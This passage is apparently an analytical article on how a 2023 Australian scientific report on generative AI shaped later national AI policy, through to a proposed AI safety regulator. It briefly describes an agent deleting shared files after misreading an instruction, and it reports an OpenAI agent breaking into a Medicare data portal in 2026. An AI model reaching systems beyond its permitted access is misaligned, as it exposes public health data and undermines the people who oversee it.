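The omission affects the report's account of risk. When a model only produces text, a person usually reads the result before anything happens. A lawyer can notice an invented reference and delete it. If an agent misunderstands an instruction to tidy up a shared folder, the files may be gone before anyone looks. A filter on the model's replies won't necessarily help, because the reply can be a polite and accurate note saying the job is done. Useful safeguards instead limit which systems the agent can reach, require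 it to ask before it does anything irreversible, and keep a record of its actions that somebody checks.

Agents could fit into the report's categories of technical, contextual and systemic risk, and the report warned that some emerging risks were hard to forecast. But that warning was too general to give officials a reason to ask what a model should be allowed to do on a government network. The question became urgent in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare data portal.

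## What influence did it have on Australian AI policy?

Bell and colleagues made no recommendations, so the report's influence can't be measured by checking which ones the government adopted. Australia's AI policy changed considerably after March 2023, but much of that would probably have happened anyway, because ChatGPT had worried ministers in many countries and the European Union was already writing a law. It makes sense to credit the report with a policy only if there is evidence that somebody used it, such as a citation in an official document, a minister's statement, or an author's use of the same ideas in later work.

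### The discussion paper

Husic released the report alongside *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, the discussion paper that opened the government's consultation on regulating AI, and presented the report as the science behind that debate. The law firm HSF Kramer similarly wrote in a briefing, *Momentum is building again for AI regulation in Australia* (2023), that the discussion paper "builds upon" the report. Nickels (2023) used almost the same words in *ADM+S acknowledged for contribution to Commonwealth Governments’ discussion paper*, a news item for Burgess and Thomas's research centre.

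Neither explained what the discussion paper had taken from the report, and "builds on" is vague. In the press release announcing both documents, Husic wrote that the discussion paper built on the Labor Party's "longstanding commitment" to responsible AI.

The two documents overlap. According to Maddocks' *Have your say on how artificial intelligence should be regulated* (2023), another law firm's summary, the discussion paper covered biased algorithms, privacy, transparency and the market power of companies with large datasets. It also reviewed existing Australian laws and other countries' approaches, and asked the public 20 questions. Bell and colleagues had also covered privacy and other countries' policies. The government had their report well before the discussion paper came out, so officials very likely used it.

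But the discussion paper covered all kinds of AI, and many of its examples had nothing to do with systems like ChatGPT. Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter from a 2024 Senate inquiry, repeats the paper's examples of discrimination: software that predicts reoffending, algorithms that grade students, and recruitment tools that favour men. The paper's two examples of high-risk AI were surgical robots and self-driving cars, which reappear in the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). The rapid response report was about generative AI and contained little of use on any of these.

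The discussion paper's main proposal was a risk-based approach, in which legal requirements are stricter for systems that could do more harm. A company that uses AI to plan parcel deliveries might have no new duties, while a hospital that lets AI guide surgery might have to test it thoroughly and keep a person in charge. HSF Kramer traced this approach to the EU's draft AI Act and a Canadian directive on automated decisions. Bell and colleagues had surveyed foreign policies and may have helped officials learn about them, but they didn't propose copying any.

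The government had also begun consulting on AI regulation before ChatGPT existed. In March 2022, under the previous government, a taskforce in the prime minister's department asked for views on how to regulate AI and automated decisions. HSF Kramer noted that the taskforce had planned to follow this with a discussion paper on possible reforms, which never appeared. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in a heavily redacted brief for its minister, also dates the consultation on AI regulation from March 2022. The Rapid Response report therefore can't have put regulation on the agenda, though it may have helped revive work that had stalled.

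In *AI likely to have profound consequences for Australia* (2023), the conservative Coalition, then in opposition, welcomed both the report and the discussion paper, and called AI the most significant development in technology since the internet. It also warned the government not to "over-reach" and stifle innovation. That warning can only have been aimed at the discussion paper, because the report proposed nothing that could go too far. The Coalition wanted Australia to build AI and not just use it, but the report's findings on skills and computing power suggested this would be difficult.

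The consultation ran until 4 August 2023 and drew 510 submissions, about a fifth of them from individuals. According to Husic's summary, quoted by Nickels, most technology companies wanted the government to update existing laws, while consumer groups, human rights groups and members of the public supported new laws written for AI.

At least one submission, *Submission to the Supporting Safe and Responsible AI practices Discussion Paper consultation* (2023), recommended the report for its account of the risks and opportunities. The submission came from the Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE), which had helped to produce the report.

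### Traces in later documents

The best evidence that the government thought the report mattered comes from January 2024, when Husic went through what the government had done about generative AI in *Press conference on action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*. He began with the request to the National Science and Technology Council, followed by the consultation. He didn't mention any of the report's findings, though. To explain why governments had to set the rules, he said it had struck him at the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023 that some of the biggest names in generative AI were asking governments to regulate.

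Husic launched the interim response, the government's reply to the consultation. The main text of the response doesn't mention the Rapid Response Information Report. Officials attributed their conclusions to the submissions, work across government and international talks such as the UK summit.

The report may still have influenced the interim response. Officials sorted the risks in the submissions into technical, contextual and systemic categories, much as Bell and colleagues had done, and added two more, for opaque systems and for unforeseen risks. The first three match closely, but their names are ordinary words, and the officials didn't always use them in the same way. They classed a medical model trained on unrepresentative data as a technical risk, whereas Bell and colleagues classed a very similar example, a model that misses illness from bushfire smoke, as contextual.

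There is firmer evidence that some of the report's authors had an influence. The interim response contains a diagram of the harms that can arise at each stage in the life of an AI system, from gathering data to producing output. Officials based the diagram on the submission from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, to which Burgess and Thomas, two of the lead authors, had contributed. Husic had also singled out that submission for its list of laws that needed updating. The two authors' influence came through this submission, written after the report, when they were free to argue for a policy.

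Regulators used the report more directly. In October 2023, DP-REG, a forum of Australia's competition, media, privacy and online safety regulators, published a study of large language models called *Working Paper 2*. *Working Paper 2* cites the report's prediction that competition for digital workers over the next two to five years would be "a key risk for Australia". Job figures so far have mostly contradicted that prediction. The regulators did not repeat the report's worst number, 100 trillion parameters for GPT-4, and instead cited other sources that put it at about 1 trillion.

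The regulators also worried that people could use generative AI to swamp public consultations, making it hard to consider genuine submissions. Bell and colleagues had used the same example for systemic risk. The regulators' next working paper, in 2024, was about "multimodal foundation models", the report's term, which DP-REG also shortened to MFMs. But the October paper proposed no reforms, so the report had helped regulators explain the technology but hadn't led them to a new rule.

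The Senate inquiry passed over the report. Its history of Australian AI policy, which runs from the voluntary ethics principles of 2019 to September 2024, includes a list of critical technologies and a briefing paper on public services but omits the report. Parliament of Australia's *Developing the AI industry in Australia* considers whether the country should build its own foundation model, a question Bell and colleagues had usefully discussed, but it draws on a newer CSIRO report on foundation models for the government's options.

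In July 2023 the government issued interim guidance for public servants on tools like ChatGPT, and education ministers later agreed on a framework for generative AI in schools. Both covered the report's subject and followed soon after it, so some influence is plausible. But concerns about staff pasting documents into ChatGPT and students using chatbots to write essays would have been reason enough to act without the report.

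### A shared vocabulary, or background reading?

On a generous reading, the report gave the government a shared vocabulary and a reason to consult. Officials needed the vocabulary because they had little experience of the technology in early 2023. By the following year, four regulators were writing about multimodal foundation models. However, that term was already in the question the authors were given, so they may have helped to spread it but didn't introduce it.

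The argument about the consultation is weaker. Husic is very unlikely to have waited without the report, given the unfinished work from 2022, the Chief Scientist's public warning in January 2023 and the laws under way in Europe and Canada. Still, a minister is in a better position to open a debate about a new technology if scientists have just explained it, and Husic clearly saw some value in that, since he published the two documents together.

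The report seems to have been more than background reading in 2023, when ministers and regulators used it. Events and politics appear to have overtaken it since then, as the government's later decisions have more obvious causes.

### The mandatory guardrails

In the interim response, the government promised to consider binding safeguards for AI in high-risk settings. It grouped the options under testing, transparency and accountability, the headings it had also used for most of the submissions' proposals for preventing harm. For example, a developer might have to test a system before and after release, publish its limitations, and make a named person responsible for its safety. The government committed only to consulting on "the case for and the form of" such rules. At the press conference, Husic was more definite, saying the government was working to introduce them.

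In February 2024 the government set up a temporary AI Expert Group, with members from law, ethics and technology. The group had until 30 June to advise on what should count as "high risk" and what the guardrails should require.

The government published a voluntary safety standard in September 2024, along with a proposal for ten mandatory guardrails. Information Age reported the proposal under the headline *Australian govt proposes EU-style AI regulations*. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* lists high-risk uses from other jurisdictions in an attachment. The government asked the public to choose between three ways of making the guardrails law: adapting existing laws sector by sector, passing a framework law and amending other laws to fit, or passing a single AI Act for the whole economy.

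The Senate committee preferred an AI Act. It also wanted the law to list general-purpose models, including large language models, as high-risk, which would have covered most of the systems in the report. The senators had their own reasons for this, having asked Amazon, Google and Meta what data they used to train their models and learned very little. When they gave Google a list of 28 of its products and asked which had supplied user data for training, the company repeated that it used publicly available data and referred them to its privacy policy. Bell and colleagues had complained about the same lack of information in 2023.

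The report could plausibly have influenced the guardrails, because it accompanied the consultation that led to them. The influences the government acknowledged were the submissions and developments overseas. In January 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources said Australia was "closely monitoring" what other countries were doing, and named the EU, the United States and Canada.

Even if the report helped to bring about the guardrails, they never became law. Husic left the ministry in May 2025, and that August the Productivity Commission advised the government to pause them until it had checked existing laws for gaps. The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped them and relied mainly on existing laws and regulators.

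The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), instead lists narrower measures, including enforceable industry codes on online safety and criminal penalties for deepfakes made without the subject's consent. It also confirms that the government had ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, which could have let developers train models on protected work without permission. Bell and colleagues had only set out the questions about copyright in their report. On the day it came out, the Coalition asked for protection for the media and other creators.

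### From the Safety Institute to a proposed regulator

The government announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2025, shortly before the plan. It followed the example of Britain and the United States, which had announced similar institutes around the time of the UK summit two years earlier. Husic mentioned those institutes at his press conference in January 2024, but he had no plan for an Australian one and gave the work on voluntary standards to the existing National AI Centre.

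Part of the institute's job is to study the dangers of the most capable models, which Bell and colleagues mentioned only as a public concern. Charities such as Good Ancestors Policy campaigned for a body of this kind in 2023 and are more likely than the report to have influenced it.

In July 2026 the government announced an Office of AI and a national framework. This decision, too, can be explained without the report, because officials had known since at least May 2023 that no single agency led on AI policy.

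The next step came after an OpenAI agent broke into Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government didn't learn of the break-in until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

On 10 November the government proposed an AI safety regulator, less than a year after dropping the mandatory guardrails. The report didn't cover agents, so it probably had little influence on the proposal.
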